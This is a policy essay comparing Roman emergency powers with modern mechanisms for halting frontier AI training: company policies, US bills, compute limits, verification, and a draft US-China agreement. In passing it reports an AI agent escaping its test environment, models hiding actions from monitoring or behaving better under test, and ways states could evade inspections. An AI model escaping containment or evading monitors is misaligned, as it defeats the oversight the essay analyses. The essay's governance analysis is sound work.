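By October the arrangement had become what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, calls a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published the framework, so it was unclear which models it covered or who had access to the text. Outsiders therefore cannot check how long officials may delay a release or whether a developer can appeal. They also cannot check whether the framework extends to internal use or training, though nothing public suggests that it does.

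Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could directly affect safety, because the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch. If American officials can make a developer withhold a model from foreign testers until the officials have finished with it, they may lose a second opinion that could catch their mistakes.

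There is a good case for keeping the hacking tests secret, because publishing them would reveal which attacks the government fears most and could let developers train their models to perform misleadingly on them. These reasons do not apply to the rules on who decides, how long a review may last and how a company can challenge the result. The administration could publish the framework's rules and keep the tests secret, as Commerce publishes its general export rules but keeps individual letters private.

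## Pauses meant to bind several developers or countries

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide, but it bound no other company, so OpenAI and any laboratory in China could keep training. A wider pause would need a common limit, a way to check compliance, and someone with the authority to begin and end it. Researchers have worked out possible limits and checks in some detail, but they and the companies have mostly left open who would order the pause.

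### Why a rival carries on

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two developers each gain 3 points if both pause and 1 if both carry on. If only one pauses, it gains nothing and its rival gains 4. Each developer does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 point instead of 3.

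A small change in the payoffs makes a pause much easier to arrange. Carrying on alone may be worth only 2 to a developer if what it builds might harm it too. A developer that is sure its rival has stopped would then prefer to stop as well, so proof that the others have stopped could be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, a pause needs penalties because each developer gains by cheating even when everyone else is honest.

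Companies did pause alone in 2026, but only briefly. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its test environment (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

A country that pauses alone also gives its rivals time to catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. These are rough guesses, and rivals that train on the outputs of the leader's models might slow down once those models stopped improving. Six months could still be enough to repair a fault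 in one model, but it is unlikely to be enough if nobody knows how to make such models safe.

### What the companies have asked for and offered

Amodei and Pachocki signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. It asks for tools that could slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A day later, Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter.

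The letter's signers wanted the means of slowing down to exist before anyone had to decide whether to use them. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. It also leaves open who would order one. Building the means first is sensible because inspectors and monitoring equipment take a long time to prepare, but it postpones the question governments are most likely to disagree on.

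In a post described in The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, Altman and Pachocki call for an international body that could slow frontier development if needed. Such a body would still need members and a voting rule.

Others want the companies to start without waiting for governments. In a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Later that month President Trump and several chief executives agreed on voluntary standards, including independent audits and safeguards to keep models out of systems they should not enter. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A voluntary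 accord cannot force a company to stop a run, and rivals that agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin notes that the two did not set the first limit, choose anyone to check compliance, or suggest consequences for a company that broke the rules.

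Pachocki had outlined a similar scheme the week before. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each company would individually adopt the common limits and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough, so each would order its own stop. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and his reply addressed how to measure capability, not who should give the order.

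Companies can adopt some limits alone. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. But a limit that the leading companies write for everyone could also preserve their lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself and remarks that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive called for a slower race. However, the leader has the most to lose from slowing down, and Altman and Elon Musk, who run rival companies, both responded favourably to his call. Still, a smaller company would have good reason to distrust a limit set just above the leader's latest model.

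### A limit on how well a model predicts text

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The model gives a probability *p* to each word or word fragment that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln *p* for the ones that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would forbid a company to go below a certain perplexity.

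One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it also reflects better algorithms and data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks it is much better than compute alone for this reason. Kaplan reveals that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would therefore not have covered them.

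Kaplan nevertheless sees three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. First, it misses much of what makes a model capable, because it does not account for reinforcement learning. Second, it is easy to game. A company might only need to leave the kind of text used in the test out of its training data, which would make the model look weaker than it was. Third, it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could keep improving their models without bringing them closer to the limit.

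Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among models whose parameters anyone can download, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52 per cent as fast at a fixed perplexity as at the frontier (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that the result may not transfer, especially if companies could improve only at a fixed perplexity. They would then put more money and staff into reinforcement learning, so the cap's real effect would probably be smaller.

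### Three plans for a compute pause

Researchers outside the companies have mostly preferred to limit compute, which inspectors can measure from outside without testing the model. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" to keep anyone from training with more than a set amount of compute. They cite possible limits of 10²⁵ operations for a run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster, but do not commit to either. They chose compute because tests for dangerous abilities can miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

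A cluster with the highest permitted speed, running at full capacity, would reach 10²⁵ operations in 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours. At a more realistic 40 per cent of capacity, it would take almost three days, so a committee that needed a week to meet would be too late to halt the run before that point.

This may be why the plan relies so much on automatic controls. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest hardware that could shut down a cluster, remotely or automatically, once it passed the limit. They also suggest offline licensing, under which a chip works only while it holds a licence for a certain amount of computing. Whoever issued the licences could impose a pause by not renewing them. An official's inaction would therefore stop the run, unlike the consuls' inaction in 431 BC, which left Rome without a dictator.

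Under the framework, regulators would write the rules, and an expert panel would regularly revise the limits as better algorithms made smaller runs more dangerous. But the framework gives nobody the job of declaring an emergency, hearing a developer's objection or lifting the pause. An automatic limit can take effect without anyone declaring an emergency, but someone still has to decide when to raise it, and a developer with a good case for an exception would need someone to hear it.

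*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists what governments would need for a halt but doesn't propose a numerical limit. It separates the capacity to restrict training from the capacity to restrict inference and later modification. It then compares five plans, which assign the power to decide very differently.

In a "last-minute wake-up", world leaders act together after AI has already done substantial harm. A moratorium on producing new AI chips would ideally also be joint, but Barnett and colleagues think one state could impose it alone as a last resort. It would leave existing chips running, so it could not interrupt a run in progress. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a third plan, which relies on states threatening to sabotage each other's most destabilising projects. Any state able to carry out the threat could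 then decide on a halt, and its target could only protest or retaliate. Barnett and colleagues want a halt to be reversible once safety is assured, but who would judge safety depends on the plan.

### The agreement led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted the most complete of the three proposals. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring by the coalition's authorities, and smaller runs would need neither. The ban would apply as soon as the agreement took effect, so nobody would have to spot a dangerous run and order it to stop.

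The limit is strict even by the standards of 2025. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from that year, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and too high a limit could be disastrous.

Better algorithms would gradually make any fixed compute limit less effective. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the full version of the paper, uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take fewer than 10²² after a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. The agreement therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer. This ban is its most intrusive part because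 inspectors would have to interview scientists and track their work.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The council could admit other powerful states, but Scher and colleagues want to limit how many parties must agree to a change. With two members, neither could outvote the other, so each would probably have a veto in practice. Other countries could join the coalition without gaining a seat, and those that stayed outside would lose access to AI chips.

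The halt could last for decades. The full version suggests lifting it only after safety researchers have had several years of success and broadly agree that their methods work, and after governments have controls against misuse. It leaves the exact conditions open, and world leaders could add others, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. A longer list would make it easier for a member that benefited from the halt to argue that some condition had not been met.

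The draft also concentrates on training. Its rationale is that governments need to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because controlling inference would take more invasive measures. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI already doubt that their companies' strongest internal models are safe to release. If they are right, a ban on training alone would come too late.

### Checking that a pause is real

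Inspectors would first have to find the chips. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated the technology for each step. They gave their highest rating to tracking shipments through manufacturers and to inspecting data centres, both of which are possible now if governments allow them. Chips that report their own location got the lowest rating, meaning that no working prototype existed.

Records and inspections can miss a site that its owner is determined to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests adding satellite images, suppliers' records of other equipment, and visits during construction to look for hidden rooms. A well-guarded data centre that is underwater or otherwise concealed would still be hard to detect. Voluntary chip registration would not solve the problem either, because the United States and China would each suspect the other of holding some chips back.

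A low limit on training makes the search much harder. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a reasonable figure for Nvidia's H100, about 130 chips could complete a prohibited run of 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. They would cost around $4 million at the price Scher and colleagues give, and would fit in an ordinary room, where satellites would not detect them. The agreement tries to prevent this by banning more than 16 such chips outside monitored sites, since 16 would need about two years for the same run. The rule makes sense, but enforcing it still requires finding the people who break it.

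Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know whether the chips are training a new model or running inference on an existing one, which would often still be allowed. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a government that controlled its own data centres might disguise one as the other, or split a large training run across several small sites. Limiting the speed of the connections between chips is a promising remedy, because large training runs usually need to exchange far more data than inference does. Better methods of training across distant sites could make this less effective. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because it involves so much inference itself.

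For now, the most dependable check is continuing physical access for inspectors. Devices attached to the chips could eventually do more. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes hardware that could report how much compute and data a run had used without exposing the model, which would suit military sites. These devices are still only a proposal, and they could reveal nothing about a data centre that did not have them.

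Hidden training runs inside known data centres have become easier to detect. In many training runs, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can detect this kind of training when someone hides it among declared inference work. The method catches most long runs within a day.

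The method also lets inspectors check the readings continuously without accumulating false alarms. With an ordinary test that has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 60 independent daily checks would produce at least one false alarm about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), and each false alarm could set off a diplomatic quarrel. But the method is a research result that no government uses. It would probably work less well on training that avoids the common rhythm, and it needs a meter on the right building.

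The last task is to confirm that a stopped run has not resumed. At a known site this is fairly easy with existing tools, because inspectors, cameras and power readings can show whether the chips are idle. This is much better evidence than the augurs had in 327 BC. But a checkpoint is a file, so a company could copy it to another country before the inspectors arrived, and nobody can yet prove that no copy exists. Inspectors could match each model on the market to a run they had verified, but this would miss a model that its owner kept secret. Confidence that a run has stopped everywhere therefore depends on how well inspectors did the first task, finding the chips.

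### One state's trigger and every state's veto

If one state could order a pause for everyone, it might do so when a rival was about to overtake it. Suppose a country is six months behind and demands a nine-month halt because of a danger only its own intelligence service has seen. It could close its declared data centres, let inspectors confirm this, and catch up at a hidden one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections might also reveal trade secrets. A country that was ahead could abuse the power too, by calling for a halt just after finishing its own run.

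Suspicion would weaken a joint pause even if every state were honest. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a slower pace so that safety work could catch up. In Amodei's later summary of the plan, the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. China's leaders could easily conclude that Washington wanted them to accept a limit and stay behind. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which either government could use to warn the other but not to give it orders.

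Governments could also turn the systems used to enforce a pause against their own citizens. The full version of the agreement concedes that tracking researchers and centralising chips could help an authoritarian government. It argues that the present course is worse, because superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. That is a serious argument for some agreement, but it does not settle who should control the inspectors. The agreement also suggests narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries, which would do more to reduce the risk of abuse.

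Requiring every state's consent would prevent one state from abusing the power, but it could also prevent a necessary halt. Suppose each state would recognise a real danger and agree to stop 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Two states would both agree about 90 per cent of the time, ten about 60 per cent, and fifty about 8 per cent. Real governments influence each other, so the figures would not fall this fast. But a government that knew its consent was essential could withhold it to win concessions, such as more chips or an end to sanctions.

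Because the ban in the proposed agreement would already be in force, neither the United States nor China could block the halt by refusing consent later, but either could probably prolong it by refusing to relax it. This would protect against a reckless restart. It would also let the country that is behind hold the other back indefinitely, and the country that is ahead might then prefer to leave the agreement. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

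The Chemical Weapons Convention has a rule that falls between these two extremes. Under Article IX, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. One state can therefore start an inspection that its target cannot block alone. Governments could apply the same rule to a brief pause in training, though a pause would disrupt the target more than an inspection does. No member demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because each feared that others would demand one in return.

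## What the cases share and where the Roman comparison fails

The Roman rule and several modern designs let one person start an emergency measure. They differ more in what happens afterwards, because Rome had little formal review and usually left the dictator to decide when he had finished.

| Design | Who triggers it | Who else must agree | Who reviews it | Who ends it | Check on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
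| Roman dictatorship | Either consul, usually on the senate's advice | Nobody | Augurs, for religious flaws | The dictator, by resigning | No formal check |
| Anthropic's policy | Chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer, by withholding approval | Nobody, on the likeliest reading | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust hear of the decision | The same two people, jointly | Staff reports; METR's evaluators |
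| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Safety, security and research teams | No rule for a disagreement | No published procedure | No published procedure | Monitoring software |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No named person | Internal councils | Internal councils | Presumably the councils | Internal |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Nobody, after consulting one official | Secretary's hearing officer; a court once the order is final | Secretary, expiry or a court | No express duty to inspect |
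| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary, after an incident | Nobody, after consulting two officials | Secretary on request; an appeals court | Secretary or a court; no expiry | Audits, remote data, inspections |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce, by petition | A federal judge | The judge beforehand | Presumably the court | Presumably the court |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A majority of commissioners, unless they delegate | The EU's General Court | Commission or court | Information requests, model evaluations |
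| June 2026 export-control letter | Commerce Secretary | Nobody | A court, if someone sues | Commerce Secretary | Threat of penalties |
| Draft US–China agreement | Nobody; the ban applies from the start | Probably both countries, to relax it | Executive Council | Executive Council | Inspections, chip tracking |

Anthropic's policy and its draft bill each involve two parties in the decision to halt work. Under the policy, either party can apparently cause a halt by withholding approval, because work continues only if both approve. A halt is harder under the draft bill because both must act to stop the work.

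### What a second official changes

Suppose two officials watch for dangerous training runs and make mistakes independently. Each misses 20 per cent of necessary halts and orders a halt on 5 per cent of the occasions when none is needed. Nobody has measured such rates for real officials, so these figures only illustrate how the rules work.

If either official may order a halt alone, a dangerous run continues only when both miss the danger, which happens in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, of dangerous cases. A safe run continues only when neither orders a halt, which happens in 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 per cent, of safe cases. The other 9.75 per cent of safe cases are false halts.

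If both must agree, a dangerous run stops only when both recognise the danger, which happens in 64 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8). The other 36 per cent are missed halts. A safe run stops only when both wrongly judge it dangerous, which happens in 0.25 per cent of cases (0.05 × 0.05).

If a halt is necessary on 1 per cent of occasions, then out of 10,000 occasions it is necessary on 100 and unnecessary on 9,900.

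| Rule | Missed halts | False halts |
|---|---|---|
| Either official may act | 4 | 965.25 |
| Only one official exists | 20 | 495 |
| Both officials must agree | 36 | 24.75 |

Letting either official order a halt, instead of requiring both, prevents 32 missed halts and adds 940.5 false ones. That is about 29.4 false halts for each missed halt prevented, so letting either official act is better if a missed halt is more than about 29 times as harmful as a false one.

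In the earlier example, a three-day halt cost $14.4 million in idle chips, so the either-may-act rule would be better if a missed halt cost more than about $423 million. For a 45-day halt, the threshold would be about $6.3 billion. These thresholds depend heavily on how often a halt is necessary. If one were necessary on 10 per cent of occasions, the rule would be better once a missed halt cost about 2.7 times as much as a needless one. At 0.1 per cent, the ratio would be nearly 300. No one knows which rate is closest to the truth, and that uncertainty may matter more than any plausible difference in the officials' skill.

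Giving the power to a single official is never the best option in this example. Moving from two required signatures to one official prevents 16 missed halts and adds 470.25 false ones. Letting either of two officials act prevents another 16 and adds another 470.25. So if missed halts are harmful enough to justify trusting one official, they also justify giving a second official the same power. If they are not, it is better to require both signatures. By this arithmetic, Rome's rule, which let either of two consuls act, makes more sense than a bill that gives the power to one secretary alone. The result assumes that the officials are equally accurate, and it leaves out deliberate abuse, which would be easier if a second official could order a halt.

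### When both officials have the same reason to refuse

The calculation also assumes that one official's mistakes are unrelated to the other's. But the consuls of 431 BC shared a reason to refuse, and the two US secretaries in the July bills serve the same president.

Suppose that in 15 per cent of dangerous cases some shared pressure makes both officials miss the danger. In the other 85 per cent, each misses it independently about 5.9 per cent of the time. Each official's overall miss rate is still 20 per cent, so looking at each record separately would not show the shared pressure. If either may order a halt, they miss 15.3 per cent of necessary halts (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059²), compared with 4 per cent if all their misses were independent.

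Shared pressure also makes requiring both signatures less harmful, because the second official now disagrees less often. The rule misses 24.7 per cent of necessary halts instead of 36 per cent. If false halts stay independent, letting either official act is now better only when a missed halt is at least about 100 times as harmful as a false one. But false halts may not stay independent either, because two officials who read the same mistaken report may both sign. The second signature then does little to protect a safe run. If the officials always made the same mistakes, the choice of rule would make no difference.

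The rule may also change how officials behave. If either can act, each may leave an awkward decision to the other. If this raised each one's miss rate to 45 per cent, the two together would miss about 20 per cent, no better than one attentive official. If both must sign, the first may sign carelessly and rely on the second to catch mistakes.

A second official is therefore most useful if they have different information and different things to lose from the first, as Marcellus did when Laevinus refused in 210 BC.

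### The Roman veto is a closer counterpart to a halt

Naming a dictator created a power to act, while a halt order only stops an activity. The Roman veto, or *intercessio*, is therefore the closer counterpart. According to the entry "Intercessio" in Smith's Dictionary, it was meant to stop proceedings because of a procedural fault or another sufficient cause. A magistrate could use it against another of equal or lower rank, so one consul could stop the other. A single tribune could also use it, even if the other tribunes disagreed.

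As a tribune, Tiberius Gracchus, who later reported his own ritual mistake as consul, stopped one part of an official action and let the rest go ahead. A court had convicted Lucius Scipio of embezzling public money, and a praetor was about to carry out the sentence. Gracchus kept Scipio out of prison against the opinion of his fellow tribunes, but he let the state seize Scipio's property. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let a secretary stop some uses of a model and allow others.

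The Romans made it easier to stop an action than to take one. Theodor Mommsen, in a passage that *The History of Old Rome* reprints, writes that when colleagues disagreed, the Romans did not count votes but "gave the Nay precedence over the Yea". One tribune could therefore forbid an action even if all the others supported it, but any one of them could block a prosecution he brought. Mommsen does not defend the rule, but there is a sensible defence. A mistaken veto generally leaves things as they were, and people can try again later, whereas a mistaken execution or war is much harder to undo. If this is right, the veto rule supports giving one person the power to halt a run more strongly than the nomination of dictators does.

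A company could object that this comparison is backwards. The tribunes used the veto to protect people from officials, and Smith's Dictionary traces it to wrongs done to a person in a tribune's presence. A government halt order is an official's act against a private company. The closest equivalent to a tribune would then be someone who could veto the secretary's order on the company's behalf, and the rule that "no" prevails would favour the company.

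This objection is strong against a government order but weak against a halt inside a company. If one of two executives can stop the company's own run, this closely resembles one consul vetoing another. A secretary's order resembles the veto only in that it stops something. The argument about mistakes still applies to the order, but only if the company is left in much the same position as before, as it generally is after a halt of a day or two.

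### Long and selective halts

A power to stop things can become a power to get things done, as it did in Rome. *How the Tribune of the Plebs Used Veto to Shape Roman Politics* (Soulard, 2026) describes how the veto, a protection for plebeians, became a tool that ambitious politicians used to push through reforms. In Livy's account of the 370s BC, the tribunes Licinius and Sextius proposed laws on debt, land and the consulship, and their colleagues vetoed them. Licinius and Sextius responded by blocking the election of chief magistrates, which left the state without any for five years. Historians doubt that the gap lasted so long, but the tactic is plausible. The two men eventually got their laws passed, including one that opened the consulship to plebeians.

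The US Commerce Department's bargain with Anthropic in June 2026 was similar. Anthropic's promise of government testing before release may be a good one, but an official who can keep a company stopped until it agrees to something has more than the power to halt.

People can also capture a power to stop. Around 416 BC two tribunes proposed dividing up public land. Livy says that the senate's leaders, who wanted to prevent this, canvassed the other tribunes with "persuasion, warning, and promises" and won over six, though one veto would have been enough. Giving more people the power to halt makes it less likely that all of them will miss a danger, but more likely that one of them will panic or do a favour for a rival. If ten officials could each stop a run, and each independently halted 5 per cent of safe runs (the false-halt rate used earlier), about 40 per cent of safe runs would stop (1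 − 0.95¹⁰).

A halt that stops every company training a similar model changes their competitive ranking very little, but a halt that stops only one company helps its rivals. A final order under the FRONTIER Act, renewed once, could last 180 days and erase a six-month lead, even if the company never paid a fine and later won in court.

Levinson and Balkin's *Constitutional Dictatorship* defines such a dictatorship as the right to make and apply binding decisions "unhindered by timely legal checks". Because of the word "timely", an order that a judge could examine within two days would hardly meet this definition. The FRONTIER Act's provisional order, which generally prevents judicial review for up to 45 days, comes closer, although it covers only one kind of activity. The comparison with the veto is therefore fair at the start of a halt but becomes less fair with each week without independent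 review.

### Separating the declaration from the power

By custom, a consul named someone else as dictator, while a US secretary would both declare the danger and sign the halt order. Levinson and Balkin see the separation between declaring an emergency and exercising emergency powers as a central feature of the Roman design, along with the dictator's limited term. In the American pattern they describe, the president announces a crisis, Congress grants new powers, and usually nobody repeals them. Officials keep these powers in reserve and sometimes use them in a very different context.

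The government's use of export and procurement laws against Anthropic in 2026 fits this description well. A Roman dictator's power ended when he resigned, and the next emergency required a new nomination. A halt statute would remain available to every later secretary, including those its sponsors would not have trusted.

*The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino 2004) distinguishes emergency powers built into a constitution, on the Roman model, from powers that a legislature delegates to the executive by ordinary statute, and observes that stable democracies now rely mostly on statutes. The July bills take the statutory approach, which lets the legislature define the power narrowly and amend it after a bad experience. However, a president can veto an amendment that would remove the power, so Congress may find it much easier to grant than to withdraw.

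A halt order appoints no commander, so copying the Roman separation exactly would make little sense. Once the chips stop, the main decision left is when they may start again. A modern law could give that decision to someone other than the person who ordered the halt, much as the US nuclear regulator, not the operator, must authorise a restart after a reactor exceeds a safety limit. The Secretary would then have less reason to order a halt to gain leverage in a negotiation, because someone else could end the halt before a deal was reached.

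Levinson and Balkin also use the phrase "distributed dictatorships" for the spread of largely unreviewable power among expert agencies. They mention the Federal Reserve's response to the financial crisis and the Centers for Disease Control's power to impose quarantines. A quarantine is probably the better model for a halt, since both restrict an activity over a danger that may not have caused harm yet. But health officials can test a patient for a known disease, while officials who halt a training run may have to rely on a disputed test or the company's own account of what went wrong.

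### Who can see the danger

When Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Lake Trasimene, the consuls, the senate and the people of Rome all knew it, even if they disagreed about what to do. Some dangers to Rome were less clear, but the decision-makers generally had the same reports as their advisers.

When a model starts to hide its actions from monitoring software, the company's staff are the first to know. An outside official may learn of it days later or never, and giving that official more power to act alone does not change this.

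The earlier figures show how much it matters whether officials hear about dangerous runs. Suppose they hear about only half of them. If either of two officials may act, they miss 52 per cent of necessary halts, which is the half they never hear about plus 4 per cent of the rest. If both must agree, they miss 68 per cent. If they hear about 90 per cent of dangerous runs, they miss 13.6 per cent when either may act and 42.4 per cent when both must agree. In this example, two officials who must agree miss fewer necessary halts with good reports than two who can each act alone with poor reports.

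The power to halt should therefore go to someone close to the evidence, or the evidence must quickly reach whoever holds the power. Company staff have the evidence but may fear their employer, while a secretary is independent of the company but usually learns of it later. This is a good reason to let staff order a short stop and let the government make a company stop when its executives refuse.

Officials can also have evidence that the company lacks. Anthropic says that officials described the alleged weakness only verbally before the June letter. The company therefore had little chance to fix the weakness or show that it was minor. Some secrecy is reasonable when the evidence concerns a working cyberattack, but the government could let a few cleared engineers at the company see it.

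### What logs, audits and courts can establish

Job records and power readings can show whether a run stopped, and saved messages can show what an official knew before signing the order, while the augurs of 327 BC had no comparable evidence.

These records are better at showing whether a company obeyed a halt order than whether the order was right. They could prove that a model had hidden its actions on day 40, but not that it would have carried out a cyberattack on day 60, because a successful halt prevents the event that would have justified it. The Romans had the same problem after their easy victory in 408 BC, since nobody could tell whether Ahala's colleagues would have won without a dictator.

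AI reviewers can check the grounds for a halt in a way that the Romans could not check a consul's silence at midnight. The halted model still exists as a checkpoint, so testers can repeat the experiment that caused the alarm, try it under other conditions and ask a second group to do the same. If the worrying behaviour does not return, the reviewers have a reason to lift the halt, though not a conclusive one, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test. An order to delete the company's checkpoints would destroy this evidence, so it should come only after the review, if at all.

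A court cannot rerun a training run either, but it can check whether the official followed the procedure, had evidence and treated similar companies alike. Checking for equal treatment is especially useful against a selective halt, because a reviewer can do it from the government's own records without settling what the model might have done. Court review doesn't help much if the court is not allowed to examine the halt until it is nearly over.

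### What lifting a halt does not restore

Halting a training run loses almost no progress, because engineers can resume from the last checkpoint. In that respect a halt is easier to reverse than the dictatorship of Publilius, whose laws remained in force after his dictatorship ended.

A government could compensate a company for chips left idle by a mistaken halt, but it could not give back the lost time. It would struggle to restore the company's lead without also stopping its rivals for the same period, which would punish companies that had done nothing wrong. Researchers may have left by then, and customers may have signed long contracts elsewhere. If a company's value depends on being first, a mistaken halt of several months may do it almost permanent harm.

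Failing to halt a run can do more harm than halting one by mistake, because no later order can recall every copy of a stolen or published model. This favours halting first and checking afterwards when the halt is short. It does not justify repeated renewals, because the harm to the company grows over time and the argument for acting before anyone has checked is weaker after a month, when there has been time to check.

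### Did law or custom restrain dictators?

A modern legislature might copy Roman law if that law kept dictators in check, but if custom restrained them, copying the rules could create the same power without the same restraint.

Besides the six-month limit, Mommsen held that a dictator's office ended with the term of the consul who had named him. The legal sociologist Eugen Ehrlich objected in 1913 that such rules were mostly "the product of his own intellectual labour", drawn from facts they had never governed. Van den Berge agrees with Ehrlich and thinks that custom mattered more. Following de Wilde, he emphasises *fides publica*, or public trust, by which a magistrate held power on behalf of the community and owed it good faith. The historian Marianne Hartfield likewise wrote "Mos not lex", meaning that custom, not law, restrained the dictator.

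Some of the evidence for this is weak. Van den Berge retells the story of Falerii, a town the Romans besieged in 394 BC. A schoolmaster led the leading families' children out to the Roman general Camillus and offered them as hostages. Camillus had the children whip the schoolmaster back to town, and the townspeople were so impressed that they surrendered. The story shows that Romans admired good faith, but people also tell such stories about virtues they find rare.

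Van den Berge has better evidence from the political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar, who counts seven dictators whose laws significantly changed the structure of government. Writers since Machiavelli had held that a dictator could not do this. An assembly may have approved these laws, as it approved those of Publilius, so the dictators may have acted legally. But the supposed ban on constitutional change evidently did not stop them.

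The historian Benjamin Straumann takes the opposite view. According to *The Safety of the People Is the Supreme Law* in the New Rambler Review, he reads Cicero's maxim of that name as guiding consuls within the law, not placing them above it. In his view, the emergency dictatorship was also subject to law. By law he means constitutional law, the rules that govern how people exercise political power and are harder to change than other rules.

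Straumann and van den Berge disagree less than they seem to. A custom that everyone regards as binding, and that nobody can easily change, could count as constitutional law for Straumann and as public trust for van den Berge. Van den Berge also wants emergency power to stay inside the law, and rejects the legal theorist Oren Gross's proposal that officials may act outside it when they believe the nation's safety requires this. They disagree mainly about whether fixed rules or shared expectations did more to restrain dictators. The six dictators who overstayed six months without recorded controversy suggest that expectations mattered more, at least on the length of the term.

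Lazar's position is probably the most useful. Her *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009) treats laws as one of several restraints on power and calls the Roman dictatorship "widely cited but ill understood". Her *Why Rome Didn’t Bark in the Night* (2013) adds that the Romans were cautious about using the office but accepted it as legitimate, because they thought of their government as flexible and had a tradition of innovation. The election of Fabius in 217 BC fits this account well, but so does Sulla's appointment, which his supporters could present as one more innovation in a crisis.

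Van den Berge concludes that no formal limits could restrain emergency powers and still leave room to deal with every possible calamity. He recommends a "culture of justification", in which officials must always be able to give reasons for what they do. His argument is persuasive for a dictatorship, because nobody could list in advance everything a commander might need to do. It is less persuasive for a halt, because stopping a training run is one act, and a statute can specify who may order it, for how long, on what evidence and with what review. A legislature can therefore rely on written limits much more than Rome could.

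Written limits still need someone to enforce them, as the Pentagon showed when it announced its decision on Anthropic before completing the steps the law required. Custom would not have prevented this either, because a cabinet secretary depends mainly on one president and may leave Washington afterwards, whereas a Roman consul returned to a senate whose members' respect he would want for the rest of his life.

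### Which lessons carry over

Despite these differences, modern halt authorities need a backup as Rome did, because Rome's need came from the consuls' motives rather than the kind of power they held. A person who can order a halt may refuse to, whatever the law says about consent. Someone else should be able to act after a fixed time, and this backup should not answer to the same superior or lose money from the same halt.

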